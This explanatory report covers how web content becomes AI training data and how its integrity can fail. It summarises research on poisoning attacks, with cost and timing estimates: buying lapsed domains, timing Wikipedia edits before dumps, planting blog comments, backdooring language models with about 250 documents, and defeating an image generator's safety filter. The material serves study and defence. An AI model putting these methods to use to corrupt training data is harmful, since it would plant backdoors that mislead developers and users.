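# Provenance and integrity of web-scale training data without a single trusted source

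## How does web content become training data, and whom does the process trust?

The largest machine learning models learn from text and images that automated programs have copied from the public web. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image generator trains on hundreds of millions or sometimes billions of captioned pictures. Nobody can look through that much material, so the people who train models depend on others to have collected it properly. They depend on the data's *integrity*, which means that it has not changed since some reference moment, and on its *provenance*, which is the record of where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

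Both can fail by accident, as when a program drops half a page or a caption ends up with the wrong picture, or because someone makes them fail on purpose. *Poisoning* means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a *backdoor*, misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on such sabotage, describe an early case in which image classifiers did well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign once it carried a simple visual mark. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models on which AI development relies.

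Much of the web content used as training data passes through an archive run by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has scanned the public web since 2008 and gives the results away. The archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It lacks pages behind a login, including a lot of social media.

### A photograph and its caption

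Robert Kneschke, a photographer, had a picture on a photo agency's website. In 2021, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, added the picture's web address to LAION-5B, its free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. Kneschke sued, so the picture's route into the dataset is described in a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) give the technical details in their paper *LAION-5B*.

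The caption comes from the web page itself. HTML lets a site attach "alt text" to a picture, which browsers show when the picture cannot load and screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. LAION's programs searched Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags with alt text and noted the language of each text. Roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures from their original addresses. The programs threw out captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes.

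LAION ran the remaining image-text pairs through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture or a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that a picture and a matching description get vectors pointing in similar directions. The match between an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* is measured by their cosine similarity, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates.

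Kneschke's picture passed, and LAION then published a row of data about it. The row contains an identifier, the address, the caption, the height and width, the similarity score, and scores from detectors for watermarks and unsuitable content, but not the picture. In *Questions, answered*, LAION calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet", explains that it discarded the photos after scoring them, and refers researchers to img2dataset, which downloads the pictures again. A developer who later trains on this pair therefore gets LAION's caption from 2021 and whatever the agency's address returns on the day of the download.

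### An encyclopedia article

Wikipedia articles instead enter training data through "dumps", stored copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes every few weeks. Volunteers edit the live pages at any hour, but developers train on the dumps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an openly documented language model, describes how the team prepared Wikipedia for the model's training set, Dolma 3. They took the English and Simple English editions as of March 2023, stripped out the markup with a program called WikiExtractor, and discarded every document of 25 words or fewer.

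So each article in that part of Dolma 3 is the March 2023 version, including any mistakes that editors corrected in April. The same article may well appear again through Common Crawl, because wikipedia.org is among its most frequent domains and the Olmo team used its releases up to the end of 2024. A model can then be trained on two versions of one article, both written by the same community of editors.

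### An index or a stored copy

The photograph and the article illustrate the two ways of publishing a web-scale dataset that *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. In a *distributed dataset* such as LAION-5B, a *maintainer* publishes a list of pairs (url_i, c_i), where c_i is the label or caption for the i-th address, which the maintainer viewed at time t_i. The *client*, who is training a model, downloads the content at a later time t_i′. The list does not ensure that the content is the same at both times, and an attack that exploits this is called *split-view poisoning*.

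In a *snapshot dataset*, such as a Wikipedia dump or a Common Crawl release, a *curator* copies the content x_i from each address at time t_i and distributes the copy. Later changes to the live page don't affect the copy, so an edit present at t_i remains in it even if someone reverts the edit on the live page ten minutes later. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker times an edit to exploit this.

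Maintainers publish lists of links rather than stored copies, even though copies seem safer, and Carlini and colleagues attribute this to storage, privacy and copyright. The pictures LAION-5B links to take up several hundred terabytes. The copyright risk extends even to temporary copies. Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION only over the download it made to compare his picture with its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024 under a German exception for text and data mining in scientific research, and did not decide whether anyone may train a generative model on the picture. Kneschke lost again on appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). That a dispute over one temporary copy reached the country's highest civil court helps explain why few organisations want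 to distribute billions of permanent ones.

Stored copies also disappear. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes pre-training data, models and evaluation sets that their publishers suddenly withdrew, making it impossible to replicate the work built on them.

### From raw crawl to training set

A web crawl is full of menus, spam and repetition, so developers put it through a *curation pipeline* before training. The Olmo team's pipeline, which is unusually well documented, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases.

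A program first extracted the readable text from each page's HTML. Filters then removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too much internal repetition, or were not recognised as English by a language classifier. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of those documents. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the document with the latest crawl date, so a slightly altered later version of a page can displace the earlier one. After the team also cut repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained.

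Classifiers then sorted the pool into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team chose how much to draw from each. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty that went in. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the text.

None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. The quality classifier was trained on collections of chat exchanges and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad examples. It scores text by how closely it resembles the good examples.

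### Who relies on whom

Carlini and colleagues describe how clients trust websites, maintainers, curators and download tools. Everyone who uses the finished model must in turn trust what the client did with the data.

| Party | What it controls | What others take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The content an address returns | Every visitor gets the same content, now and later |
| Maintainer | The index of addresses and captions | The captions are accurate and every client gets the same list |
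| Curator | The stored copy and the moment of copying | Moderation catches malicious edits and every client gets the same copy |
| Download tool | The fetching of each address | The tool retrieves what the index lists and leaves nothing out |
| Client | Filtering, mixing and training | The model trained on the data that the client names |

A party can break this trust without any bad intent, for example if an intruder gets into a maintainer's systems or a website changes hands. Some of the roles also depend on very few people or programs. When Carlini and colleagues monitored requests for images in ten such datasets, about three quarters of the traffic carried the signature of img2dataset, so a fault in that program would reach most of the people downloading.

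The table leaves out the filter models, which also strongly affect what a dataset contains. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select which tenth of its candidates to keep, and a client who uses LAION-5B accepts that selection, usually without thinking about it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether a dataset is trustworthy may be asking one of several questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

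Data has integrity if it is unchanged. The usual way to check this is with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes and that cannot feasibly be forged. A client who computes the same hash as the maintainer has the same file, but matching hashes don't show whether the file's contents are good. In August 2024, LAION reissued its index after removing 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2024). A perfect copy of the original LAION-5B index has complete integrity but still contains those links.

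We know only roughly where the training data came from for BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books, but the exact Wikipedia dump and the preprocessing choices are unknown, and the book collection is no longer available. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild the training set. The researchers used a Wikipedia dump from August 2022 instead and ended up with a different corpus.

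Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, study an attacker whose software posts comments across many websites, for instance to favour one car maker over its rival. A provenance record could correctly list the page, date and crawl for such a comment without revealing the motive behind it.

Web content can be inaccurate or uninformative even when nobody meant to mislead, because people make mistakes or are careless. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how CLIP filtering shapes image datasets, cites extensive research showing that a large proportion of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for alt text. A caption from such a site may barely describe its picture.

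Hashes help with the first of these and careful records with the second. Honesty and truth call for evidence from outside the file.

### How few suppliers there are

BERT's training set is a classic example of dependence on one source. *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020) reports that it contained 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, so Wikipedia supplied just over 75% of the words. Anyone who could alter Wikipedia when its text was collected could have altered most of the training data.

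As training sets grew, Wikipedia became a tiny part of them and Common Crawl took its place. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open training sets. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The mix that the Olmo team drew from this pool for training is somewhat more varied. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of its tokens, and academic PDFs, the next largest source, supply 13.6%. Another 2.6% comes from a collection of mathematical web pages taken from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl's total share is nearer 79%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together provide 0.04% of the tokens.

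Other developers also depend on Common Crawl. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, names nine open text corpora built from it and observes that their developers all treat the crawl as ground truth and compete on filtering. The image-text dataset LAION-5B was also built from Common Crawl. Filtering can only remove content, so none of these projects can use it to recover pages the crawler never fetched. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses the archive to measure the web, describes its coverage as neither complete nor uniform and says the public alternatives have the same fault. The paper also finds that only 58% of 194.9 billion page captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text.

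Common Crawl holds the work of people on millions of websites, so it counts as many sources for some purposes, such as checking whether several authors agree about the date of a battle. But a single organisation chose which pages to fetch, fetched them and stores the result. If its software garbled a batch of pages, or an intruder rewrote them in storage, the damage would pass into both DCLM and FineWeb, which draw on Common Crawl. Comparing the two datasets would not reveal the damage, because both would contain the same errors. There is no sign that this has happened.

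In computer security, a *root of trust* is a party or record whose trustworthiness the rest of a system takes for granted. In their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues recommended defences for immediate use that still have such roots, since they assume that maintainers, curators and download tools can all be trusted. The team defended this as the quickest way to get any protection in place. For the longer term, they urged machine learning researchers to reassess their trust in web-scale data and begin exploring "solutions that do not assume a single root ...".

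## How can a dataset be changed without touching the dataset?

Without breaking into anyone's servers, an attacker can poison LAION-5B by changing what a listed address returns (split-view poisoning), or a Wikipedia dump by editing a page just before the dump program copies it (frontrunning poisoning). Carlini and colleagues measured how much an outsider could have done with either method. Their figures come from 2022 and 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole survey since, although later work bears on parts of it.

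Hundreds of earlier papers studied the damage an attacker could do, assuming the attacker could already edit the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a real attacker could gain that ability. Their imagined attacker has little money, no inside knowledge, and no accomplice among the dataset's maintainers and curators or the developers of download tools. The attacker can read the published index but cannot add an address or rewrite a caption.

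### Lapsed domains

People rent domain names through companies called registrars. If the holder of a name stops paying, anyone can take it over and decide what every address under it returns. Attackers have done this for years with the names of defunct banks and with names from which other websites were still loading JavaScript.

In a distributed dataset of captioned images, whoever buys a lapsed domain can swap the pictures it hosts while the captions in the index stay the same. The new owner does not need to know when a client will download the images, because the swap lasts as long as the owner keeps paying for the domain. Carlini and colleagues measured this form of split-view poisoning. Their figures exclude other ways of changing what an address returns, such as hacking a website or pressuring its operator.

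To see how common lapsed domains are, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. A domain counted as expired only if all four lookups returned no record. The team then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy domains to resell, because buying from them is often slow and expensive.

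| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
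| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their images on expired domains, since their domains have had longer to lapse. LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, had only 0.29% of its images on expired domains, but because the dataset is so large, that is nearly 7 million images, while PubFig's 6.48% is about 4,000. The team later added three datasets from 2023, which had between 0.09% and 0.24% on expired domains.

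Some expired domains host far more listed images per dollar than others, and the team assumed that an attacker would buy those with the most per dollar first. At Google Domains prices from July 2023, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for at most $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

They chose 0.01% as the yardstick because earlier experiments had poisoned models with that small a share of the data. But in those experiments the attacker had supplied both the captions and the pictures, so the low price didn't yet prove that the attack would work.

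Downloading a dataset as soon as it comes out does not guarantee safety. On the day COYO-700M came out, 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before they published the index.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. The paper presents an image dataset whose maintainers store the images themselves, partly because other people can change what an open-web link returns.

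The Pew figure doesn't estimate what an attacker could buy, because an image can vanish from a website whose owner still pays for the domain. This seems to be more common than the domain expiring. When Carlini and colleagues tried CC-3M again in 2023, about 12% of its images were no longer online, yet only about 1% had been on expired domains the year before. LAION-5B has also changed since they measured it. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Its exposure to lapsed domains may differ from the 2022 figures.

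### Counting the downloads

Replacing an image after the index is published affects only people who download the image later. Many researchers had presumably downloaded these datasets years before, and it was unclear whether anyone was still downloading the images from their listed addresses. To find out, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most listed images and three chosen at random, and logged every request to them for twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so clients lost a few images but received nothing harmful.

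The server got about 15 million requests a month, many of them from general web crawlers or ordinary visitors. The team therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, these two conditions cut the number of visiting internet addresses from 2,401 a month to 64.

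The order of the requests was further evidence that visitors were downloading the dataset. An index lists its addresses in random order, and most visitors who passed the tests for Conceptual 12M requested them in that order, from first to last. They would have had little other reason to do so.

Over six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker with the same domains could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because a client who spread a download over several internet addresses or took only part of a dataset would fail the tests. People mostly use only part of the billion-image collections. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, is a smaller set drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. However, the logs don't show how many of the counted downloads led to a trained model that anybody used.

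### A thousand pictures

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change the model by changing only the pictures. They altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. If a thousand captions that mention apples are all paired with the same photograph of a dog, such a model should learn to associate that photograph with the word "apple".

The team chose ten object categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories. For each category, they found 1,000 captions that contained its name and belonged to pictures on domains that could be bought, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated image. Buying the domains for all ten categories would have cost at most $1,000. After training, the model gave the image the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

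A second set of attacks targeted the safety filter included with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts and blocks the image if they are too close. The team paired each of ten harmless images with 1,000 captions labeled unsafe in LAION's metadata. The attack succeeded for 90% of the images according to the paper's appendix and "above 90%" according to its main text, a difference of at most one image.

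Each attack needed only 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the 0.01% yardstick. Because training a CLIP model is expensive, the team tested all twenty attacks in one training run, using up to 20,000 altered pictures in total, still only about 0.005% of LAION-400M.

This experiment is small, with twenty targets and a single model. The attacks are narrower than a backdoor, since each makes the model misread one chosen image and gives the attacker no trigger to add to others. Still, they settle the doubt about captions, because an attacker who can't write captions can pick suitable ones from the hundreds of millions in the index.

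The paper appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose reviewers published their reservations with it. They objected that the attacks work only where standard integrity protection is missing, and therefore don't expose a fundamental flaw in established security mechanisms. The team replied that this protection was missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but most of the scripts used to download them didn't check these. The maintainers of six other datasets responded to the paper by publishing hashes, which protect clients who check them.

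The reviewers' criticism about novelty is reasonable, since a security engineer would find little here that is new. But the fact that hardly anyone was checking the data matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model from those years.

### Editing an article just before the copy

Anyone can insert a false statement into Wikipedia, but other editors often remove it within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time will usually miss the dump. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker must therefore guess well when the program that creates the dump will copy the article.

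In 2022 this was easy to guess. The dump of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia published live statistics on its progress. Several copying programs ran in parallel, and each went through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that hardly changed from one dump to the next. The whole job took nearly a day, so the program might copy one article in the morning and another in the evening, but a given article came up at about the same point in every run. If a run starts at time t₀ and copies article i at time tᵢ, then

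tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" marks the times from the previous run.

The dumps do not record when the program copied each article, but Wikipedia's edit history allows an estimate. The copying must have happened between the last edit in the dump and the first one missing from it. For a rarely edited article, those two edits may be days apart. Because the programs copy articles in order, the edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. The team's estimates for past dumps were off by no more than 27 minutes on average, and their predictions for the next dump mostly fell within 30 minutes of the estimates made afterwards. They concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour.

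Vandalising Wikipedia to see how long the edit lasted would have been unethical, so the team collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022. They looked for comments containing words that editors use when they undo something, such as "revert" or "rv", and assumed that each of these edits undid the one just before it. By this measure, editors reversed about half of the unwanted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, but took more than an hour to reverse 32% of them.

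A newer study, *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), reports a longer delay. It follows newcomers to Wikipedia and searches each page's history for revisions that restore an earlier version or use the undo function, which can catch reversals without a telltale comment. When other editors undid a newcomer's edit within 48 hours, the median delay was 105 minutes. Newcomers' honest mistakes are probably harder to spot than crude vandalism, so the longer delay doesn't necessarily mean that Wikipedia's defences have weakened. But a poisoner would presumably try to write something that resembles an honest mistake.

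### Too early or too late

An attacker who edits too late finds that the program has already copied the article. One who edits too early gives other editors time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues looked for the best compromise by shifting every edit by the same amount a from the predicted copying time, so that the attacker edits article i at time sᵢ. They knew the true copying time only to within an interval, from tᵢ,low to tᵢ,high. The share of edits that end up in the dump is then at least

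A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ [1 − p(sᵢ, tᵢ,high)] · [1 − late(sᵢ, tᵢ,low)],

where the sum runs over all articles i in the set D. The first bracket is the chance that the edit survives, because p is the probability that somebody reverts it between sᵢ and tᵢ,high. In the second bracket, late is 1 if sᵢ comes after tᵢ,low and 0 otherwise, so an edit that might have come too late counts as a failure. The best value of a gave A(a) = 0.065, which is the paper's estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

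The calculation is pessimistic about the attacker's chances in several ways. It counts an edit as successful only if it is in place before the earliest possible copying time and survives until the latest, which helps explain why the result is so far below 32%. It also assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could try again after each reversal. The reversal times come only from edits that somebody noticed, so a subtle falsehood might well last longer.

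In other respects, the calculation far overestimates what an attacker could do. It leaves out limits on editing speed and account bans, and anyone who tried to vandalise millions of articles in a day would run into both. The team also picked the best a with hindsight, though they thought an attacker could come close by studying more past dumps. Nobody could realistically have rewritten 6.5% of the encyclopedia, so the figure seems best read as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article gets into the dump.

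### Other languages

The team repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The estimated share was higher than for English in 22 of them (63%). The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Smaller editions are more exposed mainly because their dumps are more predictable. A short copying run leaves less room for the timing to drift, and an edition that changes little between dumps takes about the same time to copy again. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had figures close to English's. The lowest figures may understate the risk, because the team had to infer copying times from edits. Editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have wide intervals, which lower the cautious estimate.

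Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, a version of Google's 2018 model for 104 languages, was trained only on Wikipedia. The same limits and bans apply in every language, so no attacker would reach 25.3% in practice either. But an edit to a small edition has a better chance of ending up in the training data, and it makes up a larger share of the data in that language.

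### How Wikimedia makes dumps now

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and it has since changed how it makes dumps. An engineering ticket, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), records the decision. In January 2026, the foundation stopped the mid-month dumps, began publishing files from a new system, and marked the main text files from the old system as deprecated. Its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now directs users to the new files.

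The foundation's ticket *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives the reason as guaranteed service levels and the chance to switch off the old export, so poisoning doesn't seem to have been the motive.

The new system does change the timing, because it draws on a stored table of page contents instead of visiting articles one by one. *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes the table for current text, which holds the latest version of every page on every Wikimedia site and takes in new edits daily. For these files, an attacker can no longer use an article's place in a queue to predict when it will be copied. But this may not make frontrunning harder. If the table takes in edits up to a regular hour, an attacker would need to learn only one deadline for all articles. Nobody appears to have measured this. The tickets don't describe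 a waiting period in which editors could catch a bad edit before it enters the export.

The old method may also still work for "pages-articles", a file that contains the articles without their discussion pages and is therefore a natural starting point for a training set. A Wikimedia engineer told users of the dumps that there was no plan to remove the old job that produces this file. Attackers would now have one chance a month instead of two.

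The new files come with SHA-256 checksums, a kind of cryptographic hash, according to the foundation's ticket *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The checksums don't protect against frontrunning, because the false edit is already in the file when Wikimedia computes the checksum.

Some developers may not use the dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also offers monthly snapshots, the latest version of any single article, and a live stream of every change. A developer who used the stream to keep a corpus up to date would receive the reversal soon after the false edit, but a model trained before the reversal arrived would still learn from the edit.

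### Looking for real attacks

Lapsed domains had been on sale for years before the paper, so someone could already have used them to poison a dataset. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

The researchers had the original pictures for CC-3M and checked the domains that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. When the researchers compared the files by cryptographic hash instead of by appearance, they found two more domains that fitted. The original owners still had both domains, though the records had lapsed for a while. The pictures had changed only because the sites had re-encoded them.

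LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images. The team had only the originals' CLIP vectors, which they compared with the vectors of copies downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed enough that their cosine similarity to the originals was below 0.99. They came from 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The team looked at a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

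This is reassuring about large attacks, but it can't rule out a small one. A thousand pictures were enough in the team's experiment, and that many would be very hard to find among 183 million harmless changes.

The clearest evidence of hostile material in web archives comes from sites run by opponents of AI. Some opponents run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, and others run services that feed crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed links from Reddit to eight public sites that supposedly served such material, and looked for it in Common Crawl. They found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of this material from three of the sites between January and June 2026: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain, a service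 whose developer intends it to corrupt training data. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by the developer of a third tarpit, Iocaine.

Zhang and colleagues then searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one page from Nepenthes. It was nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The page almost certainly came through Common Crawl, because its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

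The tools' developers ran the sites that got this material into the archive, without using a lapsed domain or a well-timed edit. Tarpits exist mainly to waste a crawler's time, so by a strict definition only the 14 documents from Poison Fountain are poison. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the material, and its effect is unknown. No one is yet known to have used split-view or frontrunning poisoning against a real training set.

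An attacker may not need to buy a domain or guess a schedule, because many websites let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues have since measured how often such comments survive the curation pipeline.

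## How much tampered content reaches a model, and how much is enough?

A comment under a blog article reaches a language model only if a crawler copies the page, the extraction program keeps the comment and the filters keep the page. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that all of this happens, which is the comment's *inclusion probability*, as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

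The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words, then ran the altered pages through the public tools that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, since that could have harmed the people who run and read them.

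The extraction program kept 71.9% of the comments. The rule-based filters then let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filter, and of the remainder, 47.1% passed the quality filter. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%.)

The 0.13% of crawled pages that allow comments is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because Dolma 3 contains only the much smaller set of documents that survived curation. If both shares were measured on the same base, the gap would be wider. But no attacker could comment on every page that allows it.

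The wording of a comment seems to have little effect on whether its page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. The filters score whole documents, so a 37-word comment rarely changes the score of a long page.

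An attacker would therefore gain more from choosing pages carefully than from polishing the text. The filters behind Dolma 3 are public, so anyone can check in advance which pages pass. If an attacker commented only on those pages, the main remaining losses would occur during extraction, and getting 250 comments into the data would take roughly 350 attempts. This best case for the attacker requires the developer to use the same filters and the crawler to return while the comment is still up.

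Other factors make the attack harder than it looks from the 0.13% figure. The 3.4% includes every comment section, but only about 23% of the pages in the team's breakdown of comment platforms accepted comments from people without an account. The team also could not tell from archived pages how many sites filter spam or have moderators who delete comments.

An outsider can also pay to put text on thousands of pages through advertisements, but these don't reach the training data. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML as the server sends it and does not run the JavaScript that fetches the advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on archived pages and found that 92.9% were empty and none held a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of the ads were in frames that browsers keep separate from the surrounding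 page. The other ads contained little text, and it came from Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the same percentage means more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

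The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times.

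Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a success.

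With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

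The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German at least 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

An attacker who picks pages at random from the crawl and wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about

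250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of these pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues put the number of pages between 100,000 and a million to allow for a lower inclusion probability. They consider that feasible for automated commenting software.

However, the two experiments used very different poison. The comments that passed the filters 5.5% of the time were short and fluent, and nobody has reported how often a page with hundreds of random tokens in its comment section would pass. Rewriting, if a developer uses it, can also remove poison. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. So 190,000 is probably too low for gibberish, and 250 may not be the right number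 for other kinds of poison.

### Other behaviours need other amounts

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but not that 250 are always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to give a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden tendency to misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset. Runs commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more, regardless of the amount of clean data.

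How well a backdoor works also varies between models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), attacks that made a model misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters, but at most 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops models from refusing harmful requests. Attacks that shifted the sentiment of answers worked at four sizes between 1 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. It would therefore be risky to use Souly and colleagues' result for gibberish to estimate how many documents a different backdoor needs in a different model.

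### What is left after the rest of training

Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining. Models that people use then go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they say they did not establish whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

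Their other experiments suggest that some don't. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training on clean data only. The backdoor slowly weakened. They also fine-tuned a poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The second test was easy for the defender because the fine-tuning data directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot prepare such data on purpose.

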